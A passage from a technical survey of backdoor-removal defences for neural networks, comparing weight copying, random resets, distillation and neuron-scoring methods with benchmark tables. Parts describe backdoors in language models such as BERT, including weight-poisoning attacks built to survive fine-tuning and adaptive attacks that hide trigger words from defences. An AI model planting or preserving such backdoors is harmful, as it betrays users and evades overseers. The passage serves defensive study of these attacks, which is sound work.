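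Their defender learns from the suspect function's answers on $m$ random inputs, predicts its answer on a new input, and becomes suspicious of that input if the prediction is wrong. This is close to distillation and shows what distillation needs to work. The prediction error is at most $d/m$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of functions can label in every possible way. The chance that the sample includes an altered input is at most about $m\varepsilon$. The defender therefore needs $m$ to be much larger than $d$ but much smaller than $1/\varepsilon$, which is possible only if $d\varepsilon$ is small. If a network can memorise any labelling of the clean set, its $d$ is at least $m$, so the error bound $d/m$ is at least 1 and guarantees nothing.

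Stronger guarantees require knowledge of the true task. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) treat a backdoor as a malicious choice among all the functions that do well on clean data. They show that if the true labels have no structure, querying the suspect model helps little more than having a similar number of extra clean examples.

When the labels have the right structure, one of their methods provably removes any backdoor in a way that resembles selective copying. It applies when inputs are made of $+1$s and $-1$s, every input is equally likely, and the labels are close to a weighted sum of a few products of input coordinates, with no very small weights. Each weight is an average over all inputs, so a backdoor that affects few inputs can barely change it. The defender uses the suspect model to find which products have large weights, then estimates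 those weights from clean labelled examples. The repaired function is almost the same whichever backdoor the attacker chose.

Goldwasser and colleagues take only the list of important terms from the suspect model. MEDIC relies on the teacher both to choose the important neurons and to supply the activations to copy, so an attacker can influence both.

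## Choosing which weights to inherit

A student can also take some of the teacher's weights directly. Methods of this kind copy part of the suspect model, reset the remaining weights and then train the result on clean data. If $w^*$ is the list of the teacher's weights, the student starts from

$$w = m \odot w^* + (1 - m) \odot r$$

The mask $m$ has a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for each weight to reset. The replacement values $r$ can be zeros, random numbers or weights from another model, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

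Several of these methods come from transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a general model to a new task. For example, a developer might take a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and adapt it to identify bird species. *ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares this to reusing a software library. A developer who needs only one function can leave out the rest of the code and any flaws in it.

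In transfer learning, a developer can discard more of the model than when repairing it for its original task. A bird classifier can lose most of what the teacher learned about trucks and furniture, while a repaired traffic-sign classifier still has to recognise every sign. The developer's labelled data for the new task also serves as the clean set.

### ReMoS: ranking weights by use and size

ReMoS, short for "relevant model slicing", chooses the weights to copy in four steps:

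1. Run the new task's training data through the teacher and count how often each neuron is "covered", meaning that its activation exceeds a threshold.
2. Give each weight a coverage equal to the sum of the counts for the two neurons it connects.
3. Rank all weights by coverage and by absolute size, and subtract the second rank from the first.
4. Copy the weights with the highest scores, set the others to zero, and fine-tune the whole network on the new task.

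For a weight $w_{ij}$ between neurons $i$ and $j$, with counts $n_i$ and $n_j$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{rank}(n_i + n_j) - \mathrm{rank}(|w_{ij}|)$$

Both ranks run from smallest to largest. ReMoS uses ranks because the raw values have very different ranges. In a ResNet-18, the weights had absolute values up to about 1, while their coverage on a set of indoor scenes ran from 0 to 5,374.

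For example, take 100 training images and two neurons, A and B, that feed three others, C, D and E. The images cover A 90 times, B 30 times, C 80 times, D 10 times and E 50 times.

| Weight | Coverage | Coverage rank | Size | Size rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 140 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| B to C | 110 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| A to C | 170 | 6 | 0.9 | 5 | 1 |
| A to D | 100 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
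| B to E | 80 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 | −2 |
| B to D | 40 | 1 | 1.2 | 6 | −5 |

If ReMoS copies five of the six weights, it resets the one from B to D, a large weight between two neurons that the new task rarely uses. A weight that carries a trigger's signal might have these same properties.

The ranking penalises large weights, whereas ordinary pruning deletes the smallest weights first. Zhang and colleagues treat size as a measure of how much of the teacher's knowledge a weight holds. They want the student to inherit only as much of that knowledge as it needs, so their stated goal is to maximise accuracy on the new task minus the total size of the copied weights. The ranking is a quick approximation to this goal.

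Because of the approximation, a large weight that the new task uses constantly and a small weight that it hardly uses can both score about zero. In the example, the weight from A to C has the highest coverage but only the third-highest score. A backdoor's weights might also score better if an attacker spread it over many small weights instead of a few large ones.

### How much of the backdoor ReMoS leaves

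Zhang and colleagues measure success by the inheritance rate, the share of malicious inputs that the student misclassifies. Unlike the ASR, this rate includes ordinary mistakes.

The vision test used a pre-trained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on images similar to the student's, some of which carried a trigger and a false label. Students that inherited all the weights misclassified 72.91% of triggered images. Pruning the smallest weights lowered this only to 62.61%. ReMoS reduced inheritance of the backdoor by 86%, to roughly the level of a network trained from scratch, and lost less than 2% of accuracy.

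Zhang and colleagues conclude that the large weights were critical to the backdoor. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because ReMoS selects weights by coverage as well as size, and they did not test the two separately.

The study's language models, BERT and RoBERTa, classified film reviews as positive or negative. After ordinary fine-tuning, the inheritance rate was 96.72% for backdoors planted through poisoned data and 97.85% for "weight poisoning", an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. ReMoS lowered these rates by 50% and 61%, leaving averages of about 49% and 39%. Rates for individual models ranged from 18% to 86%. Students trained on IMDB's full-length reviews averaged 56%, compared with 32% for those trained on single sentences.

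Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to repair because they have more spare weights, and because a trigger word differs more sharply from ordinary input than a small image patch does. In both the vision and language tests, the attacker trained on data similar to the student's, so the tests are closer to repairing a model for its original task than the bird example suggests.

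### SeaM: searching for a mask

Coverage shows whether a neuron is active, which is only indirectly related to whether the task needs it. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, instead search for the mask that gives the best classification. Their tool, SeaM, minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. The second term is the share of weights that SeaM keeps, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it favours a smaller share.

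Trying every mask is impossible, since even 15 weights allow 32,768 of them. SeaM therefore gives each weight an adjustable relevance score $q_i$, and keeps the weight if the score is positive. This on-off rule has no useful gradient because a small change in $q_i$ usually changes nothing. SeaM gets around the problem by treating the rule as if $m_i$ rose in step with $q_i$, a standard trick called the straight-through estimator. Each step then changes the score by

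$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \xi\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial m_i} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\right)$$

with $\xi$ as the step size. The copied weights keep their values during the search, while a new final layer learns to produce the new task's labels.

The update suggests that SeaM would drop a backdoor's weights if they lead out of neurons that are inactive on clean images. Such weights have no classification gradient, so the $\alpha/N$ term keeps lowering their scores until SeaM removes them. Fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. SeaM would keep a weight used by both the task and the trigger if it matters enough to the task.

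The "defects" that Qi and colleagues tested were adversarial inputs, not backdoors. An adversarial input is an image with small changes computed to fool the teacher, and it works even if nobody has tampered with the model. They transferred two ImageNet networks to five new tasks and measured how often images that fooled the teacher also fooled the student. The table gives averages over the five tasks, in per cent.

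| Network | Measure | Standard fine-tuning | ReMoS | SeaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Inheritance rate | 79 | 40 | 19 |
| ResNet-18 | Accuracy | 80 | 74 | 79 |
| ResNet-50 | Inheritance rate | 66 | 19 | 14 |
| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 85 | 82 | 84 |

SeaM reduced the average defect inheritance rate from 73% to 16%. Qi and colleagues report this as 57% fewer inherited defects, but it is a drop of 57 percentage points, or 78% in relative terms.

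They also report that SeaM keeps only about 10% of a model's weights in a separate experiment with easier tasks, where each new task was part of the teacher's own, such as deciding whether an image belongs to one particular class. For one CIFAR-10 network, SeaM cut the weights from 15.25 million to an average of 0.62 million per class, and accuracy rose slightly. In the defect experiment, however, SeaM removed about half of the weights, while ReMoS removed 10% of the ResNet-18's and 3% of the ResNet-50's.

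Part of the benefit may come from disturbing the copied network in any way. When Qi and colleagues added dropout to standard fine-tuning, which doesn't select weights, the inheritance rate on the ResNet-18 fell from 79% to 44%. With dropout, ReMoS reached 20% and SeaM 12%, so selection still helped, but by less than the table suggests.

*NeMo* (2025), a later paper on reusing parts of networks, builds separable modules during training. This requires control over training, which someone who has downloaded a suspect model does not have.

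### Resetting weights at random

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* picks a fixed share of each layer's weights at random and resets them to random numbers. The student model, which keeps the remaining weights, then learns to match the original model's output probabilities on clean images. This distillation needs no labels, unlike the training in ReMoS and SeaM. The reset has to come first because an exact copy would already match the original model's outputs.

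The method resets a larger share of the weights in deeper blocks of layers. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, which the student struggles to relearn from output probabilities alone. In a ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, the method resets 1% of the weights in each of the first two blocks, 3% in the next two, 9% in the next two and 27% in the last two. It also resets 1% of the first convolutional layer and 10% of the final classifier. Because the deepest blocks contain most of the weights, the total is about a fifth of the network.

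With 2,500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the method lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks from 97.18% to 3.74%, and clean accuracy from 92.74% to 91.59%. Fine-tuning on the same number of labelled images left an average ASR of 21.31%, and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) left 11.26%. The difference was largest on a clean-label attack, where the ASR was 97.14% after fine-tuning, 52.74% after NAD and 1.81% after the random reset. On a set of German traffic signs, the average ASR fell to 0.54%.

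An ablation experiment, which changes one part of a method to see what it contributes, compared three ways of distributing the random weights. Each version reset about 20% of the network. The figures are percentages averaged over the six attacks.

| Share reset in each layer | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every layer | 3.87 | 91.39 |
| Higher in deeper layers | 3.74 | 91.59 |
| Higher in earlier layers | 2.11 | 86.30 |

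Resetting more of the deeper layers is hardly better than resetting all layers equally. Distillation evidently repairs most of the extra damage that a uniform reset does to clean behaviour. Resetting too much of the early layers lowers accuracy by about five points, though it removes slightly more of the backdoor.

A calculation suggests why random choice works. If random numbers with an average of zero replace 27% of a neuron's incoming weights, its expected response to a given input falls to 73% of the original. The last two blocks have two convolutional layers each, so a signal passing through all four layers would fall to about $0.73^4 = 28\%$. This estimate ignores the random noise, the normalisation layers and the shortcuts that let signals bypass a block. The reset weakens both clean and triggered signals, but distillation on clean images then restores the clean ones.

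This explanation holds only if the defender's images do not set off the backdoor. When the defender used 2,500 photographs from another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, the ASR of an attack that blends faint noise into the image was 61.75%. For this attack and two others with subtle triggers, adding more of these photographs raised the ASR. The paper suggests that some of them contain light noise resembling the triggers. The distillation step also offers little protection against the triggers in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, which occur in ordinary images.

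The teacher's probabilities can also pass on some of the backdoor. For WaNet, an attack whose trigger slightly warps the image, the ASR was 9.86% when the student matched the probabilities and 3.16% when it learned only the teacher's top label. Doubling the number of clean images raised the ASR with probability matching to 16.67%. For BadNets, raising the poisoned share of the training data from 10% to 20% increased the ASR after repair from 3.0% to 19.3%. The paper suggests that heavier poisoning biases the teacher towards the target class and that the student inherits the bias. At 20% poisoning, ordinary fine-tuning did better, with an ASR of 6.8%.

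### A direct test of selection

None of these experiments compares a careful choice of weights with a random choice in the same method. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for BERT in *Fine-mixing*. Their defender has a BERT model that someone else fine-tuned, and can download the original model, which the researchers assume is clean. Fine-mixing keeps some of the suspect model's weights, resets the others to their values in the original model, and fine-tunes the mixture on as few as 64 labelled sentences. A further step resets the numerical representations of 200 words that changed suspiciously.

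One version picks the weights to keep at random. The other keeps those that changed most during the suspect model's fine-tuning, on the assumption that they matter most to the task. The table gives the average ASR over seven attacks, in per cent.

| Review dataset | No defence | Fine-tuning | Selected weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 25.42 | 16.64 |
| IMDB | 100 | 99.99 | 23.67 | 17.92 |
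| Amazon | 100 | 100 | 23.36 | 12.03 |

Random choice did better on all three datasets, with almost the same clean accuracy. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues think it did better because it works over a wider range of settings. In one test, random choice removed the backdoor when the defender kept between 5% and 30% of the weights, while selection worked only between 1% and 5%. The selection rule may also work poorly because the attacker's training changed the weights for both the task and the backdoor.

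The gap widened under an adaptive attack that aimed to hide the trigger word from the word-resetting step. On SST-2, the attack success rate was 59.46% with selected weights and 21.85% with random ones. An attacker can plan around a known selection rule more easily than around a random selection.

This is evidence against one selection rule, and ReMoS and SeaM use others. Still, it means a low ASR after selective copying does not show that the selection caused it. Random choice does not always remove a backdoor either. Fine-mixing with 64 examples left an ASR of 88.71% for one backdoor in a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing.

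Fine-mixing can discard most of the suspect weights because it replaces them with weights from a capable model, while *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* can replace them only with random numbers. A defender who has the original weights can also edit the difference between them and the suspect weights. *Plato's Form* (2026) does this for a language model by weakening particular directions in the weight change.

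### Copied weights and matched activations

Copied weights give the student useful abilities before training starts. In the ReMoS vision experiments, students trained on the new task from random weights reached, on average, 58% of the accuracy of fine-tuned students. Two methods that also started from random weights but matched the teacher's internal features did better, though still worse than fine-tuning. Both worked less well with the ResNet-50 than with the smaller ResNet-18. Neither used MEDIC's neuron-by-neuron importance weights, so these results apply only loosely to MEDIC.

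Copying also takes less compute. ReMoS spends a few minutes counting activations and choosing weights, then trains about as quickly as ordinary fine-tuning without running the teacher again, whereas MEDIC runs the teacher on every batch of images. Like cloning, copying weights requires a compatible architecture.

Copying weights and matching activations differ mainly in what they pass on when the defender chooses a poisoned neuron by mistake. Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 + 5x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero on all clean images but rises to 1 when the trigger is present. Copying the neuron's weights transfers the 5 exactly, and training on clean images does not change it. A clone trained to match the neuron's activations on clean images must learn the 2, but its weight for $x_2$ keeps its initial value, perhaps 0.05. The trigger then changes the clone's neuron by 0.05 instead of 5.

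If $x_2$ varies a little on clean images, the clone can gradually learn the 5 as well, and fine-tuning can gradually change a copied 5. But fine-tuning tends to make only small changes. When Zhang, Li and colleagues divided each weight after ordinary fine-tuning by its value in the teacher, most of the ratios were close to 1. Wei and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning often stops too close to the backdoored weights.

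Resetting a weight that the task needs lowers clean accuracy, but training can recover some of the loss. Keeping a weight that the backdoor needs is harder to correct, because the defender can't detect the mistake by measuring clean accuracy. A cautious defender should therefore reset as many weights as clean accuracy allows, but ReMoS resets only a few per cent of the weights in some networks.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, argue that defenders should identify the parts of a model they can trust instead of guessing which are poisoned, because backdoors vary more than clean behaviour does. Their method, T-Core, first damages the pre-trained network's performance on the new task by changing only its normalisation layers. It then learns a channel mask that restores accuracy on a small set of images it has classified as clean. T-Core treats the channels that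 help most with this recovery as trusted and keeps their original weights, then resets and retrains the others.

In practice, T-Core treats about 90% of the channels as trusted. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for starting from a small trusted core, since any backdoor channel among the 90% keeps the attacker's weights.

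## Other ways to decide which neurons matter

MEDIC favours neurons with unusual activations and a strong influence on the loss. Other researchers judge a neuron by the damage its removal would do, by its share of the output, or by the information its layer shares with the output. Some look for suspicious neurons and leave the rest unchanged. The Fine-mixing result is a reason to compare each rule with a random choice.

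### The damage from removing a neuron

Fine-Pruning ranks neurons by average activation, which ignores what the rest of the network does with their output. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Backdoor Attacks via Identifying and Purifying Bad Neurons*, point out that a quiet neuron can matter a great deal if the weights leading out of it are large. Their score, benign salience, estimates how much the loss on clean images would rise if a neuron's weights were all zero:

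$$\text{salience} = L(0) - L(w) \approx -\nabla_w L(w)^\top w$$

Here $w$ stands for the neuron's weights and $L$ for the loss on the clean set. The approximation treats the loss as changing linearly with the weights, so the defender can score every neuron with one gradient calculation instead of deleting them one at a time.

For a neuron that feeds the class logits directly, the approximation works out as

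$$\text{salience}_j = a_j\left(w_{jy} - \sum_k p_k\, w_{jk}\right)$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{jk}$ its weight towards class $k$, $y$ the correct class and $p_k$ the predicted probability of class $k$. The bracket compares the neuron's support for the correct class with its average support for all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A neuron with an activation of 0.2 and a bracket of 5 scores 1.0, while one with an activation of 2 and a bracket of 0.1 scores 0.2. Fine-Pruning would rank them the other way round. A neuron that is silent on clean images scores zero.

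Fan and colleagues apply the score only to the output layer, reasoning that a linear estimate is accurate where the network is linear. The logits are linear in those weights, but the loss is not. When the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, the bracketed term is close to zero, even for a neuron whose removal would change the predicted class. MEDIC's influence score has the same weakness.

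Their repair method, WIPER, begins with the half of the neurons with the lowest salience. It fine-tunes the model on clean images while a penalty pulls those neurons' weights towards zero. WIPER keeps updating the salience scores and penalises fewer neurons as training continues, so a useful neuron picked by mistake can recover.

Fan and colleagues combined each of two scores with each of two repair methods to separate the effect of the score from that of the repair. The table gives average percentages over six attacks on CIFAR-10. Before repair, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 97.5% and clean accuracy 86.8%.

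| Repair | Score | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Average activation | 30.3 | 80.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | Benign salience | 13.6 | 81.3 |
| WIPER | Average activation | 23.9 | 82.0 |
| WIPER | Benign salience | 5.1 | 82.9 |

Changing the score lowered the ASR by 17 to 19 percentage points, and changing the repair lowered it by 6 to 9. The difference between scores was largest for TrojanNN, an attack that manipulates chosen neurons to strengthen their response to the trigger. With Fine-Pruning as the repair, choosing neurons by benign salience instead of average activation lowered its ASR from 67.9% to 16.5%. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters, but it only compares benign salience with a weak score. Choosing neurons at random would have been a useful third comparison.

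The strength of WIPER's penalty is hard to set without knowing the trigger. On a BadNets model, a penalty ten times weaker than the recommended one left an ASR of 77.0% instead of 5.0%, while clean accuracy differed by less than half a point. Fan and colleagues recommend a slightly stronger penalty than seems necessary. They also extended the repair to four convolutional layers, which lowered accuracy on the same model by almost nine points and barely changed the ASR.

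### A neuron's share of the output

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-Guard*, trace the output back through the network. Their score is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the neurons that produced it, one layer at a time:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}\,(a_j - \tilde{a}_j)}{\sum_i w_{ik}\, a_i}\, R_k$$

$R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in one layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the layer before. $\tilde{a}_j$ is an estimate of the part of the activation that carries no useful signal. If $\tilde{a}_j$ is zero, and neuron $k$ has a relevance of 8 and receives inputs of 3 and 1 from two neurons, those two neurons get relevances of 6 and 2.

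CL-Guard turns these values into grades:

1. On each clean image, the most relevant quarter of a layer's neurons get grade 2, the next quarter get grade 1 and the rest get grade 0.
2. For each class, a neuron gets grade 0 if it had that grade on at least half of the class's images. Otherwise it gets whichever of grades 1 and 2 was more common.
3. The neuron's final grade is the highest it achieved in any class.

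Typically, about 30% of neurons get grade 2. Keeping only these would reduce accuracy too much, so CL-Guard adds randomly chosen grade 1 neurons until it has 60% of the network. It draws several such samples, measures clean accuracy with only the chosen neurons active, and keeps the most accurate combination. A random search guided by accuracy therefore chooses about half of this "critical set".

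Xiao and colleagues concede that a backdoor neuron can rank high for the attacker's target class, even on clean images. They present the third step as a safeguard against this, but the rule they describe has the opposite effect. For example, a neuron with grade 2 in the target class and grade 0 in the other nine gets a final grade of 2 and enters the critical set. Taking the lowest grade instead would exclude this neuron, but also every neuron that specialises in one ordinary class.

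In the next stage, sparse training, CL-Guard sets the outputs of all other neurons to zero and trains the critical ones on clean images. Xiao and colleagues expect this to strengthen the critical neurons and break the link between the trigger and the backdoor neurons. They acknowledge that some backdoor neurons may remain in the critical set, but argue that sparse training weakens their connections.

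Sparse training alone lowers accuracy too much, so two networks are then trained together. One uses all the weights and the other uses only a selected fraction of them. They have separate final classifiers but share the rest of their weights, and each learns from the labels and from the other's outputs. The sparse network becomes the repaired model.

In this last stage, CL-Guard stops selecting by relevance and regularly picks the largest weights for the sparse network, assuming that sparse training has made the critical neurons' weights among the largest. The relevance scores can therefore affect the final model only through the changes sparse training made to the weights. ReMoS, by contrast, prefers small weights.

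With 10% of the training data as the clean set, Xiao and colleagues report an average ASR of 2.58% over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 (their results for the individual attacks average 2.40%). Clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 92.48%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average ASR over nine attacks was 2.11%, and clean accuracy fell from 57.2% to 52.5%. The differences between methods were clearer on this larger dataset. I-BAU, which trains a model to unlearn artificial triggers, left an ASR of 5.76% on CIFAR-10 but 32.03% on Tiny-ImageNet.

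Xiao and colleagues tested the selection step by replacing the critical set with randomly chosen neurons. They report the results only in a chart, where the full method has higher accuracy and a lower ASR. They say that training a random set also helps the network forget the backdoor, but makes its accuracy harder to restore and leaves more backdoor neurons in place.

This is the opposite of the result for Fine-mixing, where random choice did better. A poor choice does little harm in Fine-mixing because a capable clean model supplies the replacement weights. CL-Guard has to rebuild any lost ability from the clean set, so the choice matters more.

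### Information shared with the final features

Benign salience and MEDIC's influence score both use labels. Developers often train encoders without labels, for example by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to different images. A defender who downloads such an encoder may not know which classes a later user will want to recognise.

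MIMIC, the method in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, scores whole layers by mutual information instead. For two quantities $X$ and $Z$,

$$I(X; Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. MIMIC estimates $m_l$, the mutual information between the output of layer $l$ and the encoder's final features, on clean images. It then gives the layer the weight

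$$\beta_l = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\frac{m_l - \bar{m}}{\sigma_m}$$

with $\bar{m}$ and $\sigma_m$ as the mean and standard deviation over the layers. The student starts from random weights. It learns to reproduce the teacher's final features and, layer by layer, its attention maps, with $\beta_l$ setting how closely each map has to match. Contrastive learning on the clean images provides a third part of the loss.

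The paper justifies this score with a measurement and a theorem. In a backdoored encoder, the estimated information rose with depth for clean images and stayed close to zero for triggered ones. By the theorem, the information can never fall from one layer to the next, because processing a signal cannot add information to it. The paper therefore concludes that the benign knowledge is mostly in the last layer.

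Neither argument shows where the backdoor is. The theorem holds for every layered encoder, clean or poisoned, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Once an encoder's weights are fixed, the output of any layer completely determines the final features, so the exact mutual information is the same at every layer. The differences that MIMIC measures must come from its estimator, a small neural network that presumably detects the connection more easily in late layers. The values are low for triggered images because the backdoor gives all these images nearly the same features, which leaves little uncertainty for any layer to reduce.

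In effect, MIMIC trains the student to match late layers more closely than early ones. That may still be a good rule, but weights that simply increase with depth might work just as well.

The experiments used 2,000 clean images and two attacks on encoders. BadEncoder manipulates the training process, while BASSL only poisons the training images. The table gives percentages averaged over six combinations of training data and later task. The MEDIC results come from a version adapted to encoders.

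| Attack | Measure | No defence | Neural Attention Distillation | MEDIC | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ASR | 97.7 | 18.7 | 14.0 | 8.1 |
| BadEncoder | Accuracy | 76.3 | 71.5 | 65.8 | 76.8 |
| BASSL | ASR | 50.7 | 17.3 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| BASSL | Accuracy | 72.9 | 70.8 | 66.3 | 74.5 |

Clean classifiers also mistakenly assign some triggered images to the target class, 10 to 20% of them in some tasks, so several of these results are about as low as they can be. MIMIC's advantage over MEDIC is clearer in accuracy, where it leads by 8 to 11 points. MIMIC's student learns from the images as well as from the teacher, which may explain much of the difference.

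Cloning alone left an ASR of 69.04%, but that test removed both the attention maps and the layer weights, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights. Removing only the weights in a separate test raised the ASR, but the paper shows the amount only in a chart. MIMIC also lowered the ASR when a quarter of the supposedly clean set was poisoned.

Another test applied MIMIC to clean encoders. The three accuracies after treatment match those for the backdoored encoders in the main experiment to two decimal places. Someone probably copied one set of figures by mistake, so this test is little help in judging how much accuracy a clean encoder loses when treated.

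### Which teacher and student to use for an encoder

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024), compared the components of encoder distillation without scoring layers. It tested four teachers, three kinds of student and six losses, using 5% of the training images.

Each teacher was a partly repaired copy of the suspect encoder. Plain fine-tuning produced the best teacher against BadEncoder, with an average ASR of 21.6%. Fine-Pruning had an average ASR of 24.5% and lost more accuracy, so selecting neurons in the teacher brought no benefit against this attack.

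The students differed in their starting weights. Without a defence, the attack success rate averaged about 81% and accuracy averaged 74.4% across both attacks and all four teachers.

| Student's starting weights | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The backdoored encoder's | 19.5 | 68.1 |
| Random | 12.8 | 63.3 |
| Random, then trained on the clean set | 13.2 | 68.6 |

Starting the student from random weights removed more of the backdoor, as in the experiments on classifiers, and training it on the clean set before distillation made up for the lost accuracy. Han and colleagues therefore recommend this "warm-up", but it helped mainly when the teacher was poor. With the fine-tuned teacher, a student that started from random weights did equally well without it. Its ASR was 11.7% and its accuracy 69.9%, compared with 12.1% and 69.5% after a warm-up.

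Of the six losses, matching attention maps as in Neural Attention Distillation gave the best balance of accuracy and ASR. Matching features directly was close behind, with almost the same accuracy and an ASR of 13.9%. AFD, another attention loss, had an accuracy of only 49.2%. Han and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a small group of highly active neurons, which may include backdoored ones. But AFD also had the lowest ASR, 11.2%, so its low accuracy seems more likely to come from copying too little of the teacher's ability.

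The study's headline result, a fall in ASR from 80.87% to 27.51%, compares different settings. The first number averages both attacks, while the second covers only BadEncoder and a student that started from the backdoored weights. Distillation reduced the ASR of BLTO, a stronger attack that optimises the trigger together with the encoder's features, only from 52.45% to 40.95%. Han and colleagues think BLTO entangles the backdoor with the features of ordinary images, so a student cannot easily learn one without the other.

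### Searching for the backdoor's neurons instead

PBP, the defence for malware classifiers by Nguyen and colleagues, first trains a fresh network to imitate the backdoored network's activation statistics. It targets the 5% of neurons or weights with the largest gradients during this training. PBP then adds random noise to the backdoored network and fine-tunes it, reversing the updates to the targeted neurons or weights in alternate rounds.

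This procedure may not find the right neurons. The fresh network also learns to classify clean files, so a large gradient may mark a neuron that the real task needs. PBP also applies neuron positions found in one network to another, although it matches only the means and variances of the two networks. A MEDIC clone, by contrast, matches its teacher's neurons image by image.

The theory requires those statistics to be the values that the backdoored model stored during training, but the printed formula computes them from the current batch of clean files, which would contain no direct trace of the trigger.

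A test of different mask sizes gives some support to PBP. When PBP marked only 0.1% of the network, the backdoor survived, so adding noise and fine-tuning are not enough by themselves. Marking 15% lowered clean accuracy. But the test varied only the number of marked neurons. Marking a random 5% would have shown whether it matters which neurons PBP picks.

The results for Windows programs also need care because part of the drop in ASR may come from the repaired model calling more files malware in general. The attack builds its trigger from features that already suggest a harmless file, and even a clean model had an ASR of about 70%. PBP left an ASR of 15–18%, far below that level, but the repaired model also flagged more harmless files as malware, and accuracy fell from 99% to about 96.5%. Even so, five other fine-tuning methods all left ASRs above 99%.

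On Android apps, where the trigger had almost no effect on a clean model, PBP reduced ASRs from between 83 and 100% to between 1 and 13%. Accuracy fell from about 98.6% to 96.8%. With only 1% of the training data, accuracy was between 91 and 96%, but a classifier that labeled every app harmless would score 90%. Nguyen and colleagues also tried three image attacks on CIFAR-10. After repair, the ASR was at most 10.3%, and accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points.

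Two older methods also look for suspects, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses both as baselines. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) disturbs the weights in the most harmful way it can find and deletes the neurons that react most, on the theory that backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive. CLP needs no data at all. It deletes a channel if the size of its weights is too far above the average for its layer:

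$$\|w_i\|_2 > \mu + u\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sizes within the layer, and the threshold $u$ is 1 in that study. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, CLP would delete about one channel in six even from a clean model.

ANP's results show how much such a score depends on its settings. ANP left an average ASR of 81.48% in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, but 13.74% in the encoder tests with BASSL. For one of the CIFAR-10 attacks, the ASR and accuracy were the same before and after ANP, which suggests that it deleted no neurons.

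### How the methods compare

The table compares these methods with MEDIC. The data column gives the size of the clean set used in the main experiments, as a share of the original training data unless otherwise noted.

| Method | What marks a neuron or layer | Unit chosen | Clean data | Final model starts fresh? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIC | Unusual activation and influence on the loss | Single activation, for each image | 5%, labelled | Yes |
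| WIPER (benign salience) | Estimated rise in loss if its weights were zero | Neuron in the output layer | 5%, labelled | No |
| CL-Guard | Share of the output, then weight size | Neuron, then single weight | 10%, labelled | No |
| MIMIC | Estimated information shared with the final features | Whole layer | 4%, unlabelled | Yes |
| PBP | Large gradient while a fresh network imitates the old one | Neuron or weight | 10%, labelled | No |
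| ANP | Sensitivity to harmful changes in its weights | Neuron | 500 samples | No |
| CLP | Unusually large weights | Channel | None | No |

Failing to detect a backdoor neuron does more harm in a model that keeps its old weights than in a new student model. MIMIC can therefore work with a score as coarse as one number per layer, while WIPER, CL-Guard and PBP depend much more on finding the right neurons.

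## How well selective cloning removes backdoors

Xu and colleagues tested MEDIC on nine backdoored models, seven trained on CIFAR-10 and two on road scenes. They compared it with fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and Model Connectivity Repair (MCR), which blends the weights of the poisoned model with those of a fine-tuned copy. All six methods used the same clean images, 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set or 0.5% of the road datasets. They ran each repair five times and scored the model at the end of training, since a defender without the trigger could not tell whether an earlier point was better.

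The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for five of the nine attacks, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Best rival | MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 (ANP) | 3.6 |
| Clean-label | 100.0 | 89.2 | 69.9 (ANP) | 16.8 |
| SIG | 94.5 | 68.3 | 41.9 (Fine-Pruning) | 1.5 |
| Polygon (road scenes) | 99.9 | 60.4 | 19.4 (NAD) | 13.2 |
| Filter (road scenes) | 100.0 | 62.0 | 19.5 (ANP) | 17.8 |

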